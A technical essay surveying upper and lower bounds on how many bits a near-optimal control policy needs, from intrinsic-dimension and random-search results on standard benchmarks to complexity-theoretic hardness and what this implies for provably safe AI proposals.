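A trained network, like a coding agent's program, gives an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe a near-optimal policy for a task, provided its weights can be written down compactly. Researchers found compact encodings for several standard benchmarks between 2017 and 2020, mostly while studying other questions. Later work can only lower these bounds, because a policy that earned a given return in 2018 still earns it on the same version of the task.

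### Training only a few numbers

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers training really has to adjust. They give a network with $D$ weights random starting values $\theta_0$ and then restrict training to

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz.$$

Here $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers and $P$ is a random matrix that turns them into $D$ shifts, one for each weight. Training changes only $z$. Li and colleagues repeat the training with larger and larger $d$ until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and they call that value of $d$ the *intrinsic dimension*. They chose 90% because the $d$ needed to fully match ordinary training varied widely.

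A toy problem shows why $d$ can be far smaller than $D$. Suppose 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. Ten adjustable parameters are enough to meet these conditions, even if each parameter shifts all 1,000 numbers in a random pattern.

| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension | Bits, at 32 per number |
|---|---|---|---|
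| Inverted pendulum | 562 | 4 | 128 |
| Cart-pole | about 163,000 | 25 | 800 |
| Humanoid | 166,673 | 700 | 22,400 |
| Pong, from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 192,000 |

The Humanoid network reliably reached the 90% mark with 700 numbers, but some runs reached it with 400, which lowers the bound to 12,800 bits. A program that rebuilds any of these policies also needs two random seeds, the code that generates $\theta_0$ and $P$, and the layout of the network. That overhead hardly matters for Pong, but for the pendulum it is probably much larger than the 128 bits.

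The pendulum and cart-pole are nearly the same task, but the pendulum needed 4 numbers and cart-pole needed 25. The difference in learning algorithms may explain this. Cart-pole used DQN, whose network has to predict the value of each action, while the pendulum's network only had to choose a force, and values can take more numbers to describe than choices do.

The 192,000-bit figure for Pong includes perception, because the network has to find the ball and paddles in the image. VIPER's 769-node tree received the ball's position as an input. If each test takes 3 bits to name an input and 32 for a threshold, and each leaf takes 2 bits, the tree needs about 14,000 bits. The difference is only a rough measure of how many bits perception needs, because the two policies also differ in form and in how they were found.

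Allowing 32 bits per number overestimates the bits needed, and one of Li and colleagues' experiments indicates by how much. They assigned random labels to 50,000 images of handwritten digits, so that a network could only memorise them. The intrinsic dimension was 190,000, or about 6.1 million bits at 32 bits per number. A plain list of the labels needs $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits per label, or 166,000 bits, plus something for matching each image to its place in the list. The bound was therefore up to 37 times too high. The factor could be quite different for control tasks. Rounding the trained numbers to fewer bits and rerunning the policy would be an easy way to check.

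The estimate also depends on the type of network, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. With the correct labels, a fully connected network needed 750 numbers to classify the digits, and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, needed 290. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the same way in every image, the fully connected network still needed 750, but the convolutional one needed 1,400. The size of the network made little difference. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

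*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension exactly, as the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of weight settings that solve the problem. In the toy problem this is 1,000 − 990 = 10. The definition counts numbers rather than bits, and a single number can hold any amount of information in its digits. The result is also specific to one network, and a policy of another form may need fewer numbers.

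### Naming a network by its place in a list

Another way to save bits is to skip training. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew the weights of 10,000 small networks at random, ran each for 20 episodes and recorded its average score. They repeated this for several network layouts on five classic control tasks.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of random networks solves a task. Anyone with the same random number generator and seed can reproduce the same list of networks, so the position of a successful network in the list is a complete description of it. The first success comes at position $1/p$ on average, and writing that position takes about

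$$\log_2(1/p)\ \text{bits.}$$

On cart-pole, over 3% of networks with no hidden layer averaged at least 195 points out of 200. The first success therefore comes at about position 33, which takes $\log_2 33\approx5$ bits to specify. Writing out the network's eight weights at 32 bits each would take 256 bits. The saving is large because most digits of the weights don't matter. A wide range of weights gets the few necessary things right, such as which way to push when the pole leans. As before, the 5 bits exclude the generator and the code that runs the network.

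| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best random network | Bits to name a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 195 | 200 | about 5 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 90 | 96 | 10 to 14 |
| Mountain car, three actions | −110 | −120 | none found |
| Acrobot | −60 | −73 | none found |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635 | none found |

The second row gives a range because fewer than one network in 1,000 solved the task, but at least one in 10,000 did.

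The last three rows are weak evidence of how long a good policy has to be. On the pendulum, the best random network was almost 500 points short, yet the short formula that Guo and colleagues found scores −152. On the continuous mountain car, the best network without a hidden layer scored 0, which is the score for doing almost nothing. But such a network can get the car up the hill by pushing in the direction of the current velocity. The random weights were probably too small to do this. They are mostly between −2 and 2, and the car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, so the push is far too weak. A much larger weight would work, but this way of drawing weights almost never produces one.

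Adding parameters to the networks can also make solutions rarer. When Oller and colleagues added a constant term to each unit, the best score on the continuous mountain car dropped from 96 to 74. The larger networks can still represent every policy the smaller ones can, since the new terms can be zero, but a random draw is unlikely to produce those values.

### One matrix for a walking robot

Random guessing would take far too long to find good controllers for the MuJoCo robots, but these controllers can still be very simple. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies, which compute each motor command as a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. Such a policy consists of one matrix and a short list of constants.

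In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found better linear policies with an even simpler method. It runs the robot with the matrix nudged in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and moves the matrix towards whichever direction got more reward. For the harder robots, the policy also subtracts each sensor's average and divides by its standard deviation. A rescaled matrix plus one constant per motor would give the same commands, so this does not make the policy more complicated.

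The table uses the sensor and motor counts of the standard OpenAI Gym robots. Its bit counts are calculated at 32 bits per entry or constant.

| Robot | Sensors × motors | Bits | Linear, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Network, as they cite it | Best linear, Mania and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 × 2 | 576 | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 11 × 3 | 1,152 | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
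| HalfCheetah | 17 × 6 | 3,456 | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 17 × 6 | 3,456 | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 111 × 8 | 28,672 | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 376 × 17 | 205,088 | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

For Hopper and Walker2d, where the coding agents' programs barely moved, a good policy therefore fits in a few thousand bits at most.

Each bound holds only for the return next to it. On HalfCheetah, 3,456 bits are enough for a return of 6,722, but perhaps not for one near the return of about 11,500 that Mania and colleagues cite for a SAC network. Pereyda and Holder avoid choosing one score by defining complexity over the whole range of scores. In practice they fit a straight line to the scores of randomly sized networks, so their figures are estimates, not upper bounds.

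The two bounds for Humanoid are consistent because they apply to different returns. The matrix takes 16 times as many bits as the 400 trained numbers of Li and colleagues, but it earns 11,600. The 400 numbers only had to reach 90% of the return from ordinary training. If ordinary training reached 6,000, say, that mark would be 5,400. Standing still for a full run earns nearly as much, almost 5,000, because Humanoid, like Ant, gets a bonus for staying upright. Mania and colleagues had to subtract this bonus during training because their search otherwise settled on robots that stood still.

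A high return also does not guarantee a sensible walk. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting approximations in the simulator than with learning reasonable ways to walk. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained in the usual way fall over after a small push and cannot get up, because each run starts from almost the same upright position. They then made the tasks harder with changes such as sometimes starting the walker on the ground. A linear policy learned to get up and move forward in these versions, but it walked less well than a network or a policy with 500 random sine-wave features. A good policy for the harder task may well be longer, since it must handle many more situations.

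Even when a good linear policy exists, copying an expert may not find it. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies to imitate an expert and got reasonable results on several MuJoCo robots, but not on Ant or Humanoid within a reasonable training time. Linear policies can control both, so the policy class was adequate. The search itself can also fail. Over 100 random seeds, Mania and colleagues' method succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots and 20% on Walker2d.

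### Why the same controller can need a huge tree

A policy that is one small matrix can still be out of reach for a tree that tests one variable at a time and holds a fixed command at each leaf. Take a single motor whose command is the average of 11 sensor readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of states. Within a box, the correct command varies by the average length of the box's sides. If the tree's command may be off by at most 0.05, the correct command can vary by at most 0.1 within a box, so the sides can average at most 0.1. Such a box has a volume of at most $0.1^{11}$, and filling the whole space takes at least

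$$\Big(\frac{1}{0.1}\Big)^{11}=10^{11}\ \text{leaves.}$$

The formula itself has 11 coefficients. A tree that allowed a linear formula at each leaf would need one leaf and no tests.

This count applies to a tree that must copy the matrix everywhere. A robot with a steady gait repeats nearly the same cycle of states, and a tree only has to cover the states near that cycle to get the same return. A few dozen leaves might be enough. That would fit the survey by Kohler and colleagues, in which at least one small student passed 3,000 points on HalfCheetah. But if the robot must also recover from pushes, the tree needs good commands in many states away from the cycle, and the number of leaves grows quickly with the number of directions in which the robot can be disturbed.

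A short description doesn't make a controller easy to verify either. The 400 numbers for Humanoid expand into a network with 166,673 weights, and a solver has to deal with all of its hidden units. Li and colleagues point out that their method doesn't make the finished network run faster, and it doesn't make proofs about the network faster either. A linear policy is much easier to verify because its only branches come from the limits on each motor. Almost all the remaining difficulty is in the physics, especially the feet hitting the ground.

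The number of bits a policy needs doesn't determine how easy it is to read. A person can learn something from Hopper's 36 numbers, but hardly anything from Humanoid's 6,409. "Network number 33" is a shorter description than either, but a reader learns nothing from it until a program has generated the weights.

### Measuring the boundary between actions

These bounds all come from particular known policies. A more general approach is to look at the shape of the regions in which a policy takes each action. In *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou (2026) argues that the difficulty of reconstructing an optimal policy depends on the boundaries between these regions, not on the number of states. One measure Pokou proposes is the total length of the boundaries, or their total area when there are three state variables.

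A policy that chooses between two actions on a square of 100 × 100 cells takes 10,000 bits to store as a lookup table, one per cell. If the two actions' regions meet along a single staircase that only goes right or up, from one corner to the opposite one, the policy can instead be stored as the staircase's 200 steps, at one bit each. Halving the width of the cells raises the table to 40,000 bits but the staircase to only 400. A boundary that wanders back and forth has more steps and therefore takes more bits.

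Pokou's main theorem in this part of the paper gives conditions under which the number of regions and boundaries grows only with the number of actions, however many states there are. It makes these assumptions:

- The states and the actions each have an order, and higher states earn at least as much reward under every action.
- Higher states tend to lead to higher states.
- The advantage of a higher action over a lower one never shrinks as the state rises.
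- The action values are *submodular*, which as Pokou defines it means that the same advantage never grows as the state rises.
- For any two actions, the states in which the first is at least as good as the second form a convex set, one without dents or holes.

The third and fourth assumptions can both hold only if the advantage stays the same. Then, apart from ties, the best action never changes between a lower state and a higher one, so there is no threshold to describe. The fourth seems unnecessary, since Pokou's proof that the best action rises with the state does not use it. The last assumption is stronger than it looks, because it applies to each pair of actions in both directions. Two convex regions can only meet along a flat boundary (unless the actions tie throughout some region), so a policy with two actions reduces to one linear inequality.

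Conditions like the first three are common in stock and queue management, where the amount of stock or the length of the queue gives the states a clear order. They don't suit cart-pole, where a pole leaning far to the right is no better than one leaning far to the left. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions, which rules out the MuJoCo robots because their motor commands are continuous.

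The theorem's measure depends only on the number of boundaries, not their shape. A policy with two actions and one boundary is as simple as possible by this count, even if the boundary is so jagged that describing it takes thousands of bits. Boundary length reflects this jaggedness, but it overstates the complexity of patterns that a short program can generate. In the parity task, for example, the boundary separates every input from all of its neighbours, yet a single loop can compute the policy.

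## Problems whose good policies are provably long

The parity proof rules out only small trees. A proof that a task is intrinsically complex must cover every reasonable language, and a simple argument seems to show that no such proof can exist for a task with short rules.

### The planner argument

The argument extends the Ant planner from a few dozen random plans to all possible ones. If the simulator is exact, a controller that tries every sequence of actions at each step and starts on the best one is optimal. With no limit on computing time, its length gives the bound

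$$D_{L,\infty}(0)\ \le\ |\text{simulator}|+K(t)+c.$$

$K(t)$ is the number of bits needed to state how many steps a run lasts, roughly 10 for 1,000 steps. The constant $c$ is the length of the search code, which is the same for every environment.

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proves this bound for deterministic environments. If other agents share the environment, the simulator has to include their policies too. Hernández-Orallo also points out that the converse is false, because a complicated environment can have a very simple optimal policy. For example, an environment might show the controller an endless, patternless string of bits and reward it for repeating each one. The simulator would have to store the whole string, but the policy only has to copy the bit it is shown.

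Without a time limit, then, a task can be intrinsically complex only if its simulator is long. One example is the cart-pole track with a thousand irregular potholes, whose positions the simulator has to store. For such tasks, a counting argument gives a lower bound on policy length with no unproven assumptions. If a task has 1,000 equally likely states and a coin toss decides the correct action in each, there are $2^{1000}$ possible tasks. A policy that may be wrong in up to 5% of states is good enough for at most about $2^{286}$ of them. There are fewer than $2^{700}$ programs shorter than 700 bits, so together they handle fewer than $2^{986}$ tasks. That is less than one in 10,000, so nearly every task of this kind needs a policy of at least 700 bits.

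### Perfect chess in a few kilobytes

The planner is impractical even for cart-pole. With two possible pushes at each of 200 steps, it would have to simulate $2^{200}$ sequences, or about $10^{60}$, before its first push. The three-node tree from VIPER gets the same return with one comparison per step.

Hernández-Orallo's example is chess. A program containing the rules and an exhaustive search fits in a few kilobytes and would play perfectly given unlimited time. But a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players, and each position has about 30 legal moves, so the program would have to examine about $30^{80}\approx10^{118}$ games. At a billion billion games per second, this would take about $10^{100}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

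A table listing the best move in every chess position would answer almost immediately, but it would need more than $10^{40}$ entries. The other known ways to play perfect chess are short programs that would be impossibly slow. Nobody knows whether a program of moderate length and speed could play perfectly. Lower bounds in complexity theory usually concern problems of growing size, such as chess on ever larger boards, and those bounds imply nothing about the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

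The definition of intrinsic complexity therefore limits computing time. Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, is not strict enough. The planner bound fails for this measure, as Hernández-Orallo notes, but the exhaustive chess search adds only $\log_2 30^{80}$, or about 390 bits, so this unusable program would still count as a short solution. A fixed limit of $\tau$ steps per action, as in $D_{L,\tau}$, excludes it.

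### Short rules that need long policies

With a time limit, a task can have short rules but no short policy. The main theorem of this kind concerns *factored* decision processes, in which $n$ yes-or-no variables describe the state and the next value of each variable depends only on the action and a few of the current variables. The system administrator problems in Vos and Verwer's comparison have this form. Each variable records whether one computer is working, and a computer is more likely to fail if its neighbours have failed. If each of 100 computers depends on itself and two neighbours, about 800 probabilities describe how the network behaves when nobody intervenes, although it has $2^{100}$ possible states.

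Some processes with such compact descriptions have no compact good policy, provided that a standard assumption in complexity theory is true. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) prove this in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*.

The size of a policy here is the number of gates in a Boolean circuit that computes it. The circuit takes the bits of the state as input, combines them with "and", "or" and "not" gates, and outputs an action. Circuits are a convenient choice because a decision tree or a neural network translates into a circuit that is at most polynomially larger, and a program that runs for $\tau$ steps translates into a circuit whose size is polynomial in $\tau$. So if no polynomial-size circuit controls a process well, then no polynomial-size tree or network does, and neither does any program that chooses its actions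 in polynomial time.

The assumption is that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. P/poly is the set of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length, even if nobody knows how to find those circuits. The assumption is unproven but widely believed, and it would follow from the better-known conjecture that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

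If the assumption holds, there is a family of factored processes $M_1, M_2, \dots$ such that, for any polynomials $s$ and $a$, there are infinitely many $n$ for which every circuit with at most $s(n)$ gates earns at most $1/a(n)$ of the optimal return on $M_n$.

### Convincing a sceptic as a control problem

The proof uses a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Merlin has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes. Arthur can only do short computations, but he can toss coins to make his questions to Merlin unpredictable. A result from around 1990 is that every problem in PSPACE has such a game in which Merlin has a strategy that convinces Arthur if the true answer is yes, but Arthur will almost certainly not be convinced if it is no, whatever Merlin says.

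Allender and colleagues turn the game into a control problem in which the controller plays Merlin:

| In the game | In the control problem |
|---|---|
| Everything in Arthur's memory | The state |
| Each bit that Merlin sends | An action |
| Arthur's coin tosses | Random changes of state |
| Arthur is convinced | A reward of 1 at the end |

The process is factored because Arthur is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that changes its memory at only one place at a time, so each bit of his next state depends on only a few nearby bits of the current one.

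Suppose a small circuit controls this process well. We could then answer the original question by putting it into Arthur's memory, letting the circuit play Merlin, tossing Arthur's coins, and checking whether he is convinced. The circuit and the simulation of Arthur both have polynomial size, so together they make a small circuit for the PSPACE problem. (We can replace the coin tosses with fixed bits without making the circuit much larger.) This is a contradiction if we choose a PSPACE problem that has no small circuits.

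The same argument covers policies that are far from optimal, because one can play the game many times. Suppose the circuit earns only 1% of the optimal return, so that when the true answer is yes it convinces Arthur in 1% of games. The chance that it never convinces him in 1,000 games is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. When the true answer is no, suppose that Merlin can fool Arthur at most once in a billion games. The chance that he does so in 1,000 games is then at most one in a million. A single success in 1,000 games is therefore strong evidence that the answer is yes, so even this policy is enough to solve the problem.

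This version of the argument assumes that the policy must work from every starting state that encodes a true "yes". Averaging the return over starting states could hide failures on a few rare questions. Allender and colleagues add that, for a suitable PSPACE problem, every polynomial-size policy does badly on a non-negligible fraction of inputs. Their second theorem uses a stronger assumption to rule out small policies that achieve even an exponentially small share of the optimum.

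Earlier work had shown that computing a good policy from the description of a factored process is intractable. That left open whether every such process has a compact good policy that is just hard to find, so that any failure to find one is a failure of search. The authors compare this possibility to colouring a map with three colours, where a solution may be hard to find but is short to write down. Their theorem shows that some factored processes have no compact good policy.

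Allender and colleagues call the barrier "representational" to distinguish it from the difficulty of computing a policy. The word is slightly misleading because a *representational limit* disappears when one switches to a better language, as it does for parity. Their barrier applies to every language whose programs run in polynomial time, so it is a case of intrinsic complexity.

The planner bound still holds for these processes because Arthur's rules are short and a program that searches all possible conversations plays Merlin perfectly. That program takes exponential time to choose each bit. The theorem also gives no figure for a process of any particular size, so it does not imply, for instance, that some process with 100 variables needs a million gates.

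### Thousands of regions for a cart-pole

Control engineers face a milder version of the same trade-off between length and time. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The standard version uses a linear model, a quadratic objective and linear constraints on quantities such as the motor's force and the cart's position. This planner has a short description, but it has to solve an optimization problem at every step, which can be too slow for a small embedded computer.

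*Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) showed that the resulting policy is continuous and piecewise linear. An engineer can therefore compute all the regions and their linear formulas in advance. The controller then only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its formula. This is called explicit model predictive control.

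The number of regions can grow exponentially with the planning horizon or the dimension of the problem, because each combination of *active* constraints may have its own formula (*On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control*, 2023). A constraint is active if the plan reaches the limit it sets, for instance by using full force at the third step. If force is the only limited quantity, it can be at its maximum, at its minimum or in between at each step, which makes $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations over ten steps.

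The actual number is often much smaller, because most combinations never occur. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, computed the exact policy for a linear model of cart-pole with limits on the force and on all four state variables. The policy has 91 regions with a horizon of three steps, 191 with four, 323 with five and 1,638 with ten. Over this range the count grows roughly as the horizon to the power 2.4, which is well short of exponential. That is still a lot of regions for a task that a three-node tree can do, though this controller must also return the cart to the centre and stay within all the limits.

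The policy is long only when written as a list of these regions. Standard methods solve this type of optimization problem in polynomial time, so "solve the problem and apply the first action" is a short and reasonably fast policy. For cart-pole, the linear model takes only 20 numbers. The length therefore comes from the representation rather than from intrinsic complexity, unless the time allowed per action is too short for the solver.

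Like the tree for ten independent thermostats, a list of regions is especially wasteful when a system has nearly independent parts. For ten separate carts with three regions each, the list needs $3^{10}$ entries, although ten copies of one short rule would suffice. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) exploits this kind of structure in a group of vehicles. Its controller is suboptimal, but it stores only 432 regions in 287 kB, regardless of the number of vehicles or the length of the horizon. The standard region count grows very quickly beyond three vehicles or from a horizon of ten steps.

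A small example shows how little performance a simpler policy may lose. A machine has ten steps to move a load a set distance of up to 10 metres, and can move it at most 1 metre per step. The penalty for each move is the square of its length, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls by 10% each step. The best plan starts with short moves and makes each one about 11% longer than the last until they reach the 1-metre limit. The formula for the first move depends on how many of the later moves reach the limit, so it has ten pieces.

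A much simpler policy divides the remaining distance by the number of steps left. For a total distance $x$, its cost is about $0.0651x^2$, which is at most 9.5% above the optimal cost of at least $0.0595x^2$. With five such loads moved at once, the list for the optimal first moves has $10^5$ regions, while the simple policy is still one line applied five times. If a cost 10% above the optimum is acceptable, nearly all of that list is unnecessary.

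Engineers also use distillation for this purpose. Karg and Lucia trained networks to copy the exact controller's actions and compared them with polynomials and with students that keep the regions from a shorter horizon and refit their formulas. They report that the networks were more accurate for the memory they used. They also prove that a network can represent any such controller exactly, but the number of layers in their construction can grow with the number of regions. The proof therefore does not guarantee a short description, and the evidence for small networks comes from the approximate copies.

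### Do real tasks resemble the hard ones?

Very simple physics can produce a complicated optimal policy. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs an example with a single state variable $s$ between 0 and 1. One action doubles $s$ and drops the whole-number part. The other does the same and then adds $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The controller gets a point whenever $s$ is at least one half and loses a small amount whenever it uses the second action.

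In binary, doubling $s$ shifts its digits one place to the left, and the controller earns a point when the first digit is 1. With $H=4$ and $s=0.8125$, which is 0.11010 in binary, the first action gives 0.1010 and the second gives 0.1011. The extra 1 moves one place to the left at each step and earns a point when it becomes the first digit. The best policy is to use the second action whenever digit $H+1$ of $s$ is 0.

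As $s$ increases from 0 to 1, that digit keeps switching between 0 and 1, so the policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces. With $H=20$, a tree that compares $s$ with thresholds would need about two million leaves. Dong and colleagues prove that even reaching 92% of the optimal return requires a piecewise linear policy to have a number of pieces exponential in $H$, which rules out networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width. But a program can compute the digit in one line by rounding $2^{H+1}s$ down and checking whether the result is even. The example therefore belongs with the other representational limits rather than with the processes of Allender and colleagues.

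To see how common such cases are, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random processes whose dynamics had at most four linear pieces and computed the optimal policies for a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the policy had more than 100 pieces. With a second method of generating the processes, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% of the policies had more than 1,000 pieces. These counts are for exactly optimal policies, and the load-moving example shows that a near-optimal policy can be much simpler.

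The paper looks more closely at one process whose optimal policy has 765 pieces. DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy for it, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. The paper attributes this to a limit on what the network can represent, but that may be only part of the explanation. A two-layer network of this size can produce up to 16,385 linear pieces, which is too few for the exact action values, which have about 40,000, but more than enough for a function that only has to pick the right action. Training may have failed to find such a function. When the controller also planned three steps ahead, by comparing just eight action sequences, it came close to the optimum.

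Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) prove in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* that, for a broad class of processes, constant-depth circuits can represent the dynamics and rewards with polynomial size but need exponential size to represent the optimal action values. They also found some evidence in simulated MuJoCo robots, where they trained networks with two layers of 32 units to predict the next state, the reward, and the optimal action values as estimated by SAC. The errors were much larger for the action values on every robot.

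This is weak evidence that the robots need long policies. Constant depth is such a strong restriction that even parity needs exponential size in constant-depth circuits. The results also concern action values, not actions, and SAC's estimates of those values may contain unnecessary detail, so the small network's errors could come from the teacher rather than the task. For several of these robots, a policy consisting of a single matrix of a few thousand bits gets a high return.

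Dong and colleagues also looked for a realistic task whose optimal action values are too complicated for a large network, and did not find one. Their candidates included a humanoid robot with varying goals, a robot hand turning a cube, and a robot arm moving objects. In each case, a network trained with SAC for long enough reached the best known performance. Adding a planner helped the robots learn from less data but made no difference once training had converged. If the networks had been unable to express good policies, planning should have continued to help. However, a policy that a large network can express may still be too complicated for a small tree, and nobody knows the true optimum for these tasks.

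Factored processes often have compact policies in practice as well. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller, 2013) describes approximating the value of a state by a sum of terms that each depend on only a few variables. Under reasonable restrictions, the policy that follows from such a sum fits in a compact decision list, a sequence of "if" rules where the first match determines the action. Koller notes that these sums often approximate the true values well. The theorem of Allender and colleagues implies that these approximations must be very inaccurate for some factored processes, but it doesn't show that those processes are common.

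In the hard processes, unlike in most physical control tasks, the controller gets no reward until the end, and the starting state can contain any computational problem from a very large class. A walking robot, for example, gets useful feedback at every step and can correct small errors, and its state does not contain an arbitrary computational problem.

Scheduling and routing tasks are closer to the theorem's family, because their states do contain a puzzle. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs processes in which a direct formula gives each part of the next state, but finding the optimal first action is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no program can choose that action correctly in polynomial time for every state. This result covers only exactly optimal policies, though, and the tolerance makes a large difference here. Finding the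 shortest route through 200 addresses is a classic hard problem, but short, fast programs usually find routes only several percent longer.

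## What follows for verifying general-purpose agents

The controllers in the earlier cases each do one job, such as balancing a pole or driving a lap. A general-purpose agent can pursue many goals, including some its developers never thought of. Some AI safety researchers hope to replace such an agent's trained network with a program and prove the program safe, as Bastani and colleagues did for cart-pole. Whether this can work depends partly on how long the agent's policy has to be.

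### Two proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI run only as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to remain the best way to discover knowledge and algorithms, because training can improve a network in small steps, while a search over programs has to jump between discrete alternatives. After training, an AI system would replace the network with ordinary code that captures what the network learned. It could write the code directly or use *mechanistic interpretability*, working out from the network's weights and internal activity how it computes its outputs. They expect the replacement to cause no loss of performance.

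Their plan works only if distillation succeeds on a very large scale, producing code that keeps the network's abilities and that a prover can handle. Most of the methods in the earlier cases used only the teacher's actions or action values. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside the network, which might reveal a simple rule that is hard to infer from its behaviour. But code that replicates everything the network does would also replicate its unnecessary behaviour, such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong.

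*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a wider programme that depends much less on distillation. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the world model or bounds the probability of a violation. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the machine to refuse dangerous sequences. The AI itself can stay uninterpretable, and the paper mentions replacing networks with verifiable code only as a complementary approach.

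They also doubt that a readable policy is the easiest goal, since a policy may be more complex than the world it acts in. Their example is chess, where the rules are much simpler than a policy that plays well. That difference in complexity exists only if computing time is limited, as the exhaustive chess program showed.

### Why a general predictor has to be long

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that the minimum length of a predictor grows with its generality. Each predictor takes the bits of a sequence so far and predicts the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct. A predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to $n$ bits can generate must itself be at least about $n$ bits long.

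For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of the bit it guesses, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra lines, so every predictor fails on some sequence whose program is barely longer than the predictor itself. If the extra lines take 100 bits, no 1,000-bit predictor can learn all the sequences that 1,100-bit programs generate. Legg extends the result to reinforcement learning, because an agent that acts for future reward has to predict that reward.

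Without a time limit, however, the result has little bearing on practical tasks. Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose first $n$ bits some program can generate in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs each program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one whose output matches those bits. This takes up to $2^{62}$ steps (about $5\times10^{18}$) after 30 bits, and up to about $6\times10^{60}$ after 100 bits.

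This predictor is as impractical as the exhaustive chess program. If predictors have to be fast, the original argument applies again, because a program that contradicts a fast predictor is itself nearly as fast. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time.

### The knowledge inside a capable agent

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a related result about agents that act. Their agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then that one". They assume that for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

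An observer can work out how this environment behaves from the agent's policy alone, by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's grip works with some unknown probability. In a simplified version of the method, the observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by gripping successfully at most $k$ times in 100 attempts or by gripping successfully more than $k$ times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these options. If the robot switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" as the observer raises $k$ past about 70, the observer can infer, without watching any attempts, that the grip works about 70% of the time.

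If a transition has probability $P$, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n=1{,}001$, $\delta=0.1$ and $P=0.5$, the error is at most 0.024. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The method recovers nothing from an agent that is only good at controlling the next state, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

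*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random. The model recovered from a randomized agent is less accurate.

A lower bound on the policy's length follows, although this is an inference that Richens and colleagues do not draw. Let $K_\varepsilon$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs a model of the environment with errors no larger than the theorem allows. The recovery method is a fixed program of, say, $c$ bits, including its settings. The policy and the recovery method together make a program that outputs such a model, so

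$$|\pi|\ \ge\ K_\varepsilon-c.$$

Suppose a factory has a million machines, each with two buttons, and a coin toss for each machine decided which of its buttons starts it. An agent that can start any machine on request almost certainly needs a policy of about a million bits, minus the length of the recovery program. A controller that only has to start machine number seven needs one of those bits.

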